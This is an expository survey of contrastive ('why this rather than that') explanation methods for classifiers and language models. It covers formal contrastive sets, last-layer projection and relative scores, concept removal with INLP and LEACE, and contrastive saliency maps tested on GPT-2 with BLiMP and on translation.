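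Because of this duality, a feature that forms a contrastive set by itself, such as income, belongs to every sufficient set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that it is often quicker to find the contrastive sets, and then the smallest set that contains at least one feature from each, than to find the smallest sufficient set directly. Contrastive sets also tend to be easier to read. On six tables of data about subjects such as people, loans and emails, Ignatiev and colleagues found that contrastive sets contained between 1.4 and 3.6 features on average and were generally smaller than the sufficient sets.

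The definition lets free features take any value, including values that never occur together in practice. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a formal contrastive explanation therefore also describes an *adversarial example*, an input with a small change that alters the model's output. MiCE's editor and Dhurandhar's autoencoder are meant to keep out such unnatural inputs, but they can be informative. Ignatiev and colleagues examined a model that distinguishes real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge was often enough to make the model classify it as fake. The generator tended to leave grey pixels there, and the model had learned to detect them.

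### Any other class, or the one in question

The standard formal definition requires only that the output change, not that it change to a particular alternative. This makes no difference when there are only two classes. But suppose the lender's program can also refer applicants to a loan officer. It refuses those with a low income, refers those with a high income, a debt and no guarantor, and approves the rest. The minimal contrastive sets are still {income} and {no debt, guarantor}, but changing them now leads to different outcomes. Only {income} explains why the program approved the loan rather than refusing it, and only {no debt, guarantor} explains why it didn't refer the case.

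Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish *basic* contrastive explanations, where the foil can be any other class, from *targeted* ones, where it is a particular class. The procedure for finding a targeted explanation starts with every feature free and confirms that the foil is possible. It then fixes each feature in turn at its actual value, freeing it again if the foil becomes impossible. If the foil is refusal, fixing income at "high" makes refusal impossible, so income stays free. Refusal is still possible with the other two features fixed, so the explanation is {income}.

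The duality theorem covers only basic explanations because, with a particular foil, the hitting sets rule out the foil without guaranteeing the target. In the lender example, the minimal set that hits {income} is {income} itself. A high income guarantees that the program won't refuse the loan, but it doesn't guarantee approval, because the program might still refer the applicant.

Recent work in logic differs on how to treat the foil. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, study simple machines that accept or reject strings of characters. They say they would treat all the alternatives as equivalent for machines with more than two results. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, also keep the standard definition, but they explain why a sequence of events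 satisfies or violates a rule, so there is only one alternative. Geibinger and colleagues instead build the foil into their definitions. When the foil is "not the target", their smallest-change problem yields a standard contrastive explanation with the fewest possible features.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a version for a particular class and adds a stronger guarantee. The explanation gives new values for some features, lists others that must keep their actual values, and leaves the rest free. This guarantees that the model will output the new class whatever values the free features take. For example, the lender will refer the case if we add a debt, remove the guarantor and keep income at "high", since a low income would lead to refusal. But the algorithm accepts the first different class it reaches and gives the guarantee for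 that class. In their experiments on data with more than two classes, Ignatiev and colleagues didn't specify a foil.

### What a guarantee costs

The same experiments show that guarantees can be computed quickly for small models. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva explained 3,755 predictions by neural networks trained on 21 tables of data. An explanation took 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most, and changed about two features. DiCE, an earlier method that looks for a single counterfactual input without proving anything about other inputs, changed about as many features and took 0.41 seconds.

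However, the guarantee was often narrow. On average, only 17% of the features were free to vary. In 22% of cases none were, so the guarantee covered only the altered input itself. Choosing altered inputs that the network classified by a wider margin raised the average to 22% and reduced the share of cases with no free features to 12%.

These networks had between 273 and 1,121 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. RoBERTa-large, the language model that Ross and colleagues used for their predictors, has about 355 million. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains that size matters because a solver must answer NP-complete questions about the network to prove that a set of features is sufficient. No known algorithm can answer all such questions in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. The paper proposes starting with a smaller, simplified network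 and adding detail back only where the proof requires it, but scale remains a major challenge. Simpler models avoid this problem. For a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for finding every contrastive explanation.

Anyone can check a counterfactual input, however large the model, by running the model once to see whether it produces the foil. A solver is needed only for claims about inputs nobody has tried, such as the claim that no smaller change would work. Ross and colleagues can therefore be certain that their rewritten letter makes the model answer "on foot", but not that every word they changed was necessary.

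## What separates two classes inside a classifier

Anyone with access to a classifier's internals can find what separates two of its classes without searching for an edited input. Jacovi and colleagues do this at the last layer, where the arithmetic is simple enough to work out in full.

By that point the earlier layers have turned the text into a *representation*, a list of numbers $h$. The last layer holds a list of weights $w_i$ of the same length for each class. To compute a class's logit, it takes the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Subtracting the foil's logit from the target's gives

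$$z_t - z_f = w_t\cdot h - w_f\cdot h = (w_t - w_f)\cdot h = u\cdot h$$

where $u$ is the target's weights minus the foil's. The weights of all the other classes have dropped out, and the target leads the foil exactly when $u\cdot h$ is positive. (Many classifiers also add a constant to each logit, but it is the same for every input.)

If we picture the lists as arrows, $u$ is a direction, and only the part of $h$ that lies along it affects which of the two classes leads. To find that part, write it as $\alpha u$ and require the rest, $v = h - \alpha u$, to be at right angles to $u$. Two lists are at right angles, or *orthogonal*, when their dot product is zero. Setting $u\cdot(h-\alpha u)=0$ gives $\alpha = (u\cdot h)/(u\cdot u)$, so the part along $u$ is

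$$\frac{u\cdot h}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

This is the *projection* of $h$ onto $u$. The rest of the representation, $v$, adds the same amount to the target's logit as to the foil's, because $u\cdot v = 0$ means that $w_t\cdot v = w_f\cdot v$.

Suppose a classifier represents each biography with two numbers, and its weights are (3, 1) for dentist, (3, −1) for surgeon and (−2, 0) for accountant. One biography has the representation (2, 0.5). With surgeon as the foil, $u$ is (0, 2). The first number doesn't affect the comparison because both occupations give it the same weight, so dentist's lead of 1 comes entirely from the second. With accountant as the foil, $u$ is (5, 1). Dentist leads by 10.5, and 10 of that comes from the first number. The table shows what the classifier would output if it received only the projection.

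| Representation | Dentist logit | Surgeon logit | Accountant logit | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: (2, 0.5) | 6.5 | 5.5 | −4 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 |
| Projected for dentist against surgeon: (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 |
| Projected for dentist against accountant: (2.02, 0.40) | 6.46 | 5.65 | −4.04 | 0.69, 0.31, 0.00 |

Projecting for dentist against surgeon keeps the difference between their logits at 1 but lowers both by 6. The projection is guaranteed to preserve only the difference, although Jacovi and colleagues write in a footnote that one can discard the orthogonal directions without influencing the two logits. The accountant logit rises from −4 to 0 because the discarded number was the evidence against accountant.

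### The relative score

To measure how much a word or concept matters to the contrast, Jacovi and colleagues remove it and see how far the target's share of the probability falls, counting only the target and the foil. With $p$ for the probabilities before the intervention and $q$ for those after it, the *relative score* is

$$\frac{p_t}{p_t+p_f}-\frac{q_t}{q_t+q_f}$$

It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the intervention weakened the target relative to the foil. *The Unheard Alternative* later applied the same formula to speech recordings.

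The projection describes what the contrast depends on, but it isn't needed to compute the score. The target's share depends only on the logit difference, which is the same whether or not the representation is projected first.

Suppose hiding "Oral and Maxillofacial" changes the representation from (2, 0.5) to (2, −0.25). Dentist's lead over surgeon falls from 1 to −0.5, and its share of their combined probability falls from 0.73 to 0.38, which gives a relative score of 0.35. Hiding "Medical Center" instead gives (1, 0.5). This scores zero against surgeon because dentist's lead over surgeon doesn't change. Against accountant it scores only 0.004, even though dentist's lead falls from 10.5 to 5.5, because a lead of 5.5 still gives dentist 99.6% of their combined probability. A low relative score can therefore mean either that a phrase supports both classes equally or that the target was so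 far ahead that hiding the phrase barely changed its share.

The score can rank the words of an input by how much they favored the target over a fixed foil. It can also rank the foils for a given word or concept, to show which alternatives it helped to rule out.

### Hiding words and removing concepts

For words, the intervention is the masking described earlier. A concept such as a person's gender may not correspond to any particular word, so Jacovi and colleagues remove it from the representation instead. They take the procedure from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, who used an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It needs examples labeled for the concept and works as follows:

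1. Train a linear classifier, a *probe*, to predict the concept from the representation.
2. Project every representation onto the directions that the probe ignores, which deletes the ones it used.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting a direction $r$ of length 1 lowers the target's lead by $(r\cdot h)(u\cdot r)$. If $r$ is orthogonal to $u$, the concept can be clearly present in the representation without affecting the target's lead over the other class.

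A probe shows only that the information is there. Elazar and colleagues found that the language model BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy. A probe could detect whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, but deleting this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. Deleting the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered it to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions, as a control, lowered it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech directions.

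### A check with planted words

Jacovi and colleagues first tested their method on a model whose evidence they had planted. The task was *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). They used RoBERTa-large, as in all their experiments.

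They put "Indeed," in front of every hypothesis labeled entailment and "Though," in front of all the others. The opening word separates entailment from the other two labels but can't separate contradiction from neutral. They masked the word in 10% of the training examples so that its absence wouldn't be unusual. The trained model was right more than 97% of the time, so it had evidently learned to use the opening word.

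A good contrastive method should rank the word planted as a cue for entailment first when entailment is the target or the foil, and rank some other word first when the contrast is between contradiction and neutral. The method tested did so on 98% of 1,000 examples. It succeeded 97% of the time with a similar word planted for contradiction and 96% with one planted for neutral. It also ranked the foils correctly. When the model with the entailment cue answered "neutral", masking the planted word scored 0.101 with entailment as the foil and 0.002 with contradiction as the foil.

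Few explanation methods are tested against a known answer, so this test counts in the method's favor. But the planted word was an almost perfect cue and always came first in the sentence, while ordinary evidence is weaker and more spread out. The test also covered only masking, not concept removal.

### Overlapping words, entailment and neutral

Models often learn shortcuts for inference tasks, such as answering "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. Jacovi and colleagues asked which other label, neutral or contradiction, this shortcut steers the model away from. They used RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset, and defined *overlap* as every content word of the hypothesis also appearing in the premise.

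Removing overlap from the representation scored 0.433 for entailment against neutral but only 0.006 for entailment against contradiction, so the model relied on overlap to choose entailment over neutral but hardly used it to choose entailment over contradiction. This may be because, among hypotheses with full overlap, about 64% are entailments, 30% are contradictions and only 7% are neutral. A sentence can easily contradict another while reusing its words, but a neutral hypothesis usually adds something new. An explanation without a foil would show only that overlap matters for entailment.

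The size of these scores is more informative than their sign. Jacovi and colleagues treat the sign as meaningful when they mask words but not when they remove a concept, because removal erases the difference between having the concept and lacking it. The conclusion that overlap *favors* entailment is an inference from the statistics of the data.

A concept can be useful without being contrastive. Models can often predict the right label from the hypothesis alone, so the researchers tested the effect of removing the concept "a hypothesis-only model gets this right." On MultiNLI, the concept scored close to zero against both foils (−0.005 and −0.031). On SNLI, an inference dataset where hypothesis-only prediction works better, it scored 0.505 against contradiction and 0.463 against neutral, so it mattered a great deal, but about equally for both foils.

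Models associate words like "no" in the hypothesis with contradiction, but initial attempts to remove the concept of negation from the representation were inconclusive. Two of the researchers instead rewrote 180 hypotheses to add a negation without changing the meaning, so that "The street is crowded" became "The street is not empty". Comparing the two versions gave a score of 0.195 for contradiction against entailment and 0.051 for contradiction against neutral. The model did use negation, though testing only its last layer might have led to the opposite conclusion.

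### Gender and occupation

The second set of experiments used the BIOS biographies, which RoBERTa-large classified into 27 occupations with 87.5% accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues removed gender from the representation to find the pairs of occupations that gender separated most. These are the top five.

| Prediction and foil | Share of men in predicted occupation | Share of men in foil | Relative score |
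|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal rather than attorney | 9% | 62% | 0.804 |
| Professor rather than teacher | 55% | 41% | 0.225 |
| Accountant rather than psychologist | 63% | 37% | 0.108 |
| Nurse rather than physician | 9% | 47% | 0.084 |
| Teacher rather than poet | 41% | 53% | 0.072 |

Paralegals and attorneys do similar work, and their biographies share much of their vocabulary, so the model plausibly relied on gender to tell them apart. To find which occupation the model linked to being male, the researchers compared $u$ with the direction the removal procedure had identified as "male". For paralegal against attorney, the two pointed in opposite directions, so being male counted towards attorney.

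The score depends on the other evidence in the text as well as the imbalance in the data. Nurses and physicians differ by 38 percentage points in their share of men, and professors and teachers by only 14, yet gender mattered more for the second pair. If the rest of a nurse's biography already makes physician very unlikely, removing gender can't change the target's share much.

Jacovi and colleagues also masked every personal name and pronoun in the biographies and ranked the foils again. For paralegals, attorney ranked first (0.105), accountant second (0.012) and composer last (0.0002). Part of this spread may come from the ceiling on the target's share, since composer has almost no probability in a biography that mentions court orders and restitution, with or without the pronouns.

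Attorney is the main foil under both interventions, but their effects differ in size by a factor of nearly eight. Masking names and pronouns may leave much of the information about gender in place, because other words can reveal it too. In that case, the model is more biased than the masking result suggests. Alternatively, removing gender from the representation may also remove information about the job that correlates with gender in this dataset, in which case 0.804 overstates the model's reliance on gender. The figures fit either explanation.

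A foil can also help explain a mistake. The model labeled one surgeon's biography "physician". Without a foil, the most influential pair of words was "top medicine", which suits a surgeon just as well. With surgeon as the foil, it was "patients died". This pair is a better candidate for the cause of the error, though this is only one example.

In a last experiment, Jacovi and colleagues replaced each representation with its projection onto $u$ and measured how far the probabilities of all 27 occupations moved, using a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For biographies labeled "attorney", the divergence was 2.2 with paralegal as the foil and 0.5 with DJ. The invented classifier shows the same pattern, with a divergence of about 3.1 for surgeon and 0.008 for accountant. The direction that separates attorney from DJ also rules out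 most other occupations, so that direction alone is enough to nearly reproduce the model's output, while the direction that separates attorney from paralegal does not rule them out.

### What concept removal takes out

The reliability of the results for overlap and gender depends on how well the removal worked. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated some of the tests on BERT. INLP needed 779 projections to erase a word's grammatical role, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9%. The same number of random projections reduced it to 5%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT used grammatical roles.

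Two newer methods did better with only 41 directions, one for each role. *Mean projection* removes the difference between the average representation of each class and the average of the rest. It lowered accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions had almost no effect. LEACE, which provably removes all the information that a linear classifier could use, lowered accuracy to 87%.

This criticism applies less strongly to overlap and gender. Both have only two values, and Elazar and colleagues had to delete between 22 and 52 directions to remove the two-valued properties they tested. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered BERT's score by less than half a percentage point. Jacovi and colleagues give no scores for random directions, but the loss of dimensions alone is unlikely to explain a score of 0.804 in a model with larger representations than BERT's.

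The loss of *related* information is a more serious worry. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier findings that linear methods delete information the task needs along with the concept. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the model the correct labels for the deleted property and retraining the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, losing the property was enough to explain the damage. For gender, this check would help decide between the two explanations of the gap between removal and masking.

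Small scores are also hard to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied concept removal to inference models. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 study deleted few directions relative to the size of the representation and that random deletions varied widely in their effects, which can hide a real effect. Jin and colleagues also prove that INLP's result depends on the coordinates. Rewriting a representation in an equivalent form leaves every prediction the same but can change the number of directions INLP deletes from one to two.

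INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that other kinds of classifier can still recover a concept afterwards, and describes complete removal as largely an open problem, though *MANCE* (2026) lists several methods that attempt it. The model's last layer is also linear, so it can make little use of much of what INLP misses. But the model may still infer a deleted concept from the information that remains. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) says this is a particular concern when the concept and the labels are correlated, as overlap and entailment are.

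### Dividing the difference into parts

The direction $u$ shows how strongly a representation favors one class over another, but people can't interpret its numbers. Later work splits the logit difference into parts that people can inspect.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides the logit difference between two tokens in a language model into contributions from learned directions, or features. The model's last layer has a list of weights for every token, and the method approximates each list as an average shared by all tokens plus a combination of a few features. The average cancels when two tokens are compared. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect". The features accounted for 20.43, leaving an error of −0.06, and the largest contributions came from features related to software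 defects. Across about 8,000 such differences in six models, the typical error was 10%, and the features' total favored the same token as the full logit difference in 93% of cases. The division isn't unique, because training the features again can distribute the same difference in another way.

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) extract ten recurring visual patterns from images of an image classifier's target class and use gradients to divide the logit difference between that class and another among the patterns. One pattern from beagle images favored English foxhound over beagle. They also report each pattern's effect on the two logits separately, since the difference alone doesn't show which logit changed. Several patterns raised both logits, as expected of evidence for hounds in general. When beagle was compared with Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the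 model seldom confuses with it, more of the patterns favored beagle alone. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked patterns changed the logit difference more than removing two random ones.

One can also learn a direction between two classes instead of reading it from the weights. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) trains a linear classifier to separate internal activations that predict Alaskan malamute from those that predict Siberian husky. This works at layers where no class has its own weights, but the learned direction shows how the new classifier separates the activations, which may differ from how the model does.

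### Earlier layers

The identity $z_t - z_f = u\cdot h$ holds only for the representation that enters the last layer. If removing a concept there has no effect, Jacovi and colleagues conclude only that the last layer didn't use it, since an earlier layer may have used it already. They suspect this happened with negation. Elazar and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the beginnings and ends of phrases, which BERT may process in earlier layers.

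Applying $u$ to an earlier layer doesn't solve the problem, because the layers in between transform the representation. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the last layer's direction for a token and the direction that raises the token's logit. Halfway through the language model OLMo3-7B, the two were 75 degrees apart, where 90 would mean they had nothing in common. The researchers also used the last layer's weights to estimate how much each component contributed to a prediction. These estimates correlated at no more than 0.18 with the effect of removing the component.

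Many models rescale the representation to a standard length just before the last layer, so the logits are not a simple dot product of the original representation and the class's weights. Making the original representation longer has no effect on the logits, but a score based on those weights would still include the extra length as evidence. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, finds that between 32% and 44% of the weight direction has no effect on the logits for this reason. The weights still give the exact logit difference after rescaling, but they don't show which changes to the original representation would affect it.

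### More than one foil

Each direction $u$ compares the target with a single foil, but a biography labeled "dentist" has 26 possible foils in BIOS. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that future work could project onto a space that contains the features of all the other classes. In the invented classifier, this would discard nothing, because the directions (0, 2) and (5, 1) span the whole plane. In a real classifier, 26 directions span only a small part of a representation with about a thousand numbers.

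Another approach combines the foils into one score. For a group of classes $G$, Visser and colleagues use

$$Z_G = \log\sum_{k\in G} e^{z_k}$$

and subtract the score of one group from that of another, for example to compare all dogs with everything else. If the first group contains only the target and the second all the other classes, the difference is the logarithm of $p_t/(1-p_t)$. The combined score isn't a dot product with $h$, so no fixed direction represents it. Its gradient is the target's weights minus an average of the foils' weights, in which the most probable foils count most, and this average changes from one input to the next.

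Weighting the foils by probability can also make the contrast disappear. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) tested such a method on images. When the runner-up class had almost no probability, the method's heatmaps looked the same as those made without a foil.

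## Why a language model preferred one next word to another

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, compared with the biography classifier's 27 labels, and each choice settles both the grammar and the meaning of the next word. Yin and Neubig show why this makes a choice hard to explain, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A plain saliency map for "barking" gives the highest score to "from". "From" rules out "bark" and "barks", because a verb after it needs "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so "from" can't explain why GPT-2 preferred "barking" to either of them.

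When the foil is "crying", the map highlights "dog", because dogs bark more often than they cry. When the foil is "walking", it highlights "stop", which fits an annoying activity like barking better than a harmless one like walking.

### Three ways to score a word

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing attribution methods, which explain $z_t$, to explain the logit difference $D(x)=z_t(x)-z_f(x)$ for the whole input $x$. A star marks the contrastive version of each method. The *embedding* $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ at the model's input.

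The *gradient norm* adds up the sizes of the rates at which the output would change with each number in the embedding:

$$S_{GN}(x_i)=\|\nabla_{x_i} z_t(x)\|_1\qquad S^*_{GN}(x_i)=\|\nabla_{x_i} D(x)\|_1$$

Taking sizes discards the signs of the rates. Swapping the target and the foil changes only those signs, so the map for "barking rather than crying" is identical to the map for "crying rather than barking".

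*Gradient times input* keeps the direction by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$S_{GI}(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i} z_t(x)\cdot x_i\qquad S^*_{GI}(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i} D(x)\cdot x_i$$

A positive contrastive score means the token favors the target, and a negative score means it favors the foil. The score estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero, assuming the rates of change stayed constant along the way.

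*Erasure* makes that replacement and runs the model again. With $x_{\neg i}$ for the input in which token $i$ has become zeros:

$$S_E(x_i)=z_t(x)-z_t(x_{\neg i})\qquad S^*_E(x_i)=D(x)-D(x_{\neg i})$$

For gradient times input and erasure, the contrastive map is the target's map minus the foil's. This isn't true for the gradient norm. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the rates are (2, −1) for the target and (2, 1) for the foil. Both norms are 3, so subtracting them gives 0, but the rates for the difference are (0, −2), which have a norm of 2.

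For a single foil, erasure is slower than the gradient methods because it runs the model again for every input token. But each run produces logits for the entire vocabulary, so the same runs give erasure scores for any foil, while the gradient methods need another backward pass for each new foil.

### A test on pairs of sentences

Yin and Neubig tested the maps on choices where they could say in advance which word should matter. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences that differ slightly, with only one acceptable sentence in each pair. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" is acceptable and "Katherine can't help himself" isn't. The acceptable word, "herself", is the target, "himself" is the foil, and "Katherine" should decide between them.

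BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each testing one grammatical pattern, or paradigm. Yin and Neubig say they used 12 paradigms, though they list results for 11. These cover five phenomena:

- A pronoun must agree with the person it refers to.
- A noun must agree with its determiner, as in "this child".
- A verb must agree with its subject.
- Some verbs need a living participant, so someone can be "respected by some waitresses" but not "by some picture".
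- Words such as "ever" can appear only in certain contexts.

For each phenomenon, they wrote a rule that finds the deciding word automatically. They then used three measures to compare the maps from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) with the words the rules found. The *dot product* adds up the scores of the deciding tokens. *Probes needed* counts the tokens one must check, from the highest score down, before reaching a deciding one. *Mean reciprocal rank* averages 1 divided by the rank of the first deciding token, so it is 1 if that token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

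The contrastive maps generally agreed better with the rules on all three measures. The table gives some of the mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2, along with the average distance from the deciding word to the choice.

| Deciding word | Distance in tokens | Random scores | Gradient times input, plain | Gradient times input, contrastive | Erasure, plain | Erasure, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
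| Person a pronoun refers to (gender) | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Determiner right before its noun | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Determiner, then adjective, then noun | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Subject, with another noun before the verb | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Average of the 11 sets | | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Random scores do well because the sentences are short. For most methods, the contrast helped more when the deciding word was further away, though "further away" here means only three or four tokens. Where the determiner came right before the noun, plain gradient times input was nearly perfect, and adding the foil made it worse. But plain gradient times input tends to highlight the last word, so it would have scored well there even if it were insensitive to grammar.

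The average gains are modest and depend on the model. For GPT-Neo, the contrast raised the average for erasure from 0.61 to 0.73, but contrastive gradient times input scored 0.57, no better than random.

### Agreement with a rule is not faithfulness

A map that agrees with a rule of grammar is plausible, because the rule gives the word that a person would cite. To be faithful, the map has to highlight the word that the model used. *The Unheard Alternative* and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) both make this distinction about Yin and Neubig's test.

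The word the rule accepts and the word the model relied on can differ even in simple sentences. In "Many people have hidden away", both "many" and "people" show that the verb must be plural, but the rule accepts only "people". If a model relied on "many", a faithful map would highlight "many" and score poorly. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test but left out two of the 11 sets for this reason. The objection is weaker for "Katherine can't help herself", where no other word reveals the gender. A model that regularly gets such sentences right must be using the name, so a map that ranks "help" first is probably wrong.

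Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested faithfulness more directly by having an editor model rewrite the tokens that a method ranked highest. They rewrote the top 10% first, then more, up to 50%, until the model being explained switched from the target to the foil. A method that finds the tokens the model relied on should need less rewriting. They chose rewriting over masking because next-word predictors don't learn from masked text. They ran the test on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 95% of masked sentences were abnormally improbable, compared with about 1% of sentences rewritten by one of the editor models.

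They had trained the other version to label texts. With that version, the same editor had to rewrite an average of 34% of the tokens in sentences from film reviews when it followed the contrastive gradient norm, 36% with erasure, 41% with gradient times input and 45% with a random order. On news articles with four topics, all three methods required rewriting between 42% and 43%, against 44% for a random order. The gradient norm, which had agreed least with the grammar rules on GPT-2, did best on the reviews. The models and tasks were different, but this is another reason not to treat agreement with the rules as faithfulness.

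Every method in this comparison used a foil. The results can therefore help readers choose among contrastive methods, but they don't show whether a contrastive map is more faithful than a non-contrastive one.

### Grouping foils by the evidence against them

If "dog" rules out "crying" and "stop" rules out "walking", one can also sort foils by the evidence that rules them out. Yin and Neubig did this for GPT-2 as follows:

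1. Take a common word as the target, such as "he", and 500 sentences from Wikipedia articles.
2. In each sentence, compute a contrastive map against each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens as the foil.
3. Join each foil's 500 maps into one long list of numbers.
4. Use *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group foils with similar lists.

They repeated this for the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech, using only the two gradient methods because erasure takes a lot of computation.

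Many of the groups matched grammatical categories. For "he", one group was "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". For "page", a group contained plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors", and for the plural verb "go", a group contained singular verbs such as "looks" and "needs". For "black", one group contained colors and another contained words like "Chinese" and "European", so GPT-2 used different evidence to reject "green" than to reject "Italian".

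Similar foils could be grouped together just because their weights in the last layer are similar. The gradient depends on the foil only through these weights, so similar weights must produce similar maps. In GPT-2, these weights are also the token's embedding, so Yin and Neubig compared the groups with each word's nearest neighbors among the embeddings. The neighbors of "she" included "he", "we" and "it", and those of "tabs" included both singular and plural nouns, so the groups reflected gender and number more clearly than the embeddings did. However, these are selected examples, and Yin and Neubig did not report how many groups had a clear meaning. One group for "five" consisted only of frequent words such as "the", "to" and "in".

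The average maps for a group show which words GPT-2 relied on. Names such as "Veronica" favored "girl" over men's names, and verbs such as "dating" and "traced" favored "back" over other adverbs. The word "relativity" favored "black" over other colors, presumably because texts about relativity often mention black holes. Less intuitively, a man's name earlier in the text favored "he" over that same name, perhaps because writers avoid repeating a name. When GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name or a word of the opposite gender had often influenced the choice, which may explain some of these errors.

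### Following the difference through the layers

None of the three methods shows where in the network a word has its effect. Ferrando and colleagues trace this by splitting the logit difference into contributions from each layer. GPT-2 is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to the list. The *attention* block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the *feed-forward* block processes each token's list separately.

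The representation $h$ that enters the last layer of weights is therefore a sum. Let $x^0$ be the embedding of the latest token, $a^l$ what the attention block of layer $l$ added, and $m^l$ what the feed-forward block added. With $u$ for the target's weights minus the foil's, as before, and leaving aside the final rescaling,

$$z_t-z_f=u\cdot h=u\cdot x^0+\sum_l u\cdot a^l+\sum_l u\cdot m^l$$

Each term is how much one block raised or lowered the target's lead. If we treat the attention weights as fixed, each $a^l$ is also a sum, with one part for each token position. Adding up a position's parts over all layers gives a score for the token there. Ferrando and colleagues call this score the Logit explanation.

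However, attention mixes information between positions, so a position doesn't represent only one word. *ALTI-Logit* corrects for this by estimating how much of each position's list came from each input word. In one illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first position's list and a quarter of the second's, so its score in that layer is $10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$. The contrastive version subtracts the foil's scores from the target's.

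In "A report about the Impressionists has", the verb must agree with "report", not with the nearer plural. On the set of sentences like this, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.95 for the smallest GPT-2. It scored 0.80 without the correction for mixing, while the contrastive gradient norm scored 0.62 and erasure 0.56. On the sentences about living participants, however, the gradient norm scored 0.75 and ALTI-Logit only 0.50.

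The split also shows in which layers the model forms its preference. In sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk, the correct name had its largest effect in layers 10 and 11 of the 12 layers in the smallest GPT-2. The attention blocks in those layers contain parallel units called heads, some of which increased the correct name's lead while others reduced it. Earlier researchers had found the same two kinds of head by intervening on the model. This match is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with a grammar rule.

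Ferrando and colleagues also found single components of the feed-forward blocks that helped with grammar. One favored singular nouns after "this" or "that", for instance "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another favored plural nouns after "these" or "those", and a third favored singular verbs after singular subjects. When GPT-2 preferred the unacceptable word, the deciding word usually contributed less than when it preferred the acceptable one.

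The split doesn't trace the feed-forward contributions back to input words, so the words' scores don't add up to the whole logit difference. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows what "report" contributed but not why the model attended to it. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using the method alongside others for debugging, not as a definitive explanation.

### Translation

A translation model chooses each word using both the source sentence and the translation so far. All the methods above can score the tokens of both texts, and the contrastive scores can show which text determined the choice.

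Yin and Neubig give five examples from a model that translates English into French. In "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today", the model has to translate "it" as "il" or "elle", depending on the gender of the French word for vase. A plain map for "il" highlights the English "vase". With "elle" as the foil, the map also highlights "nouveau vase" in the unfinished French sentence, where the adjective shows that the noun is masculine. In another example, "your" could be the formal "votre" or the informal "ton". The plain map highlights only English words, which don't show how formal the French should be, while the contrastive map highlights the formal "Vous" and "pouvez" that the model had already written. Yin and Neubig didn't measure how often the contrast helps in translation.

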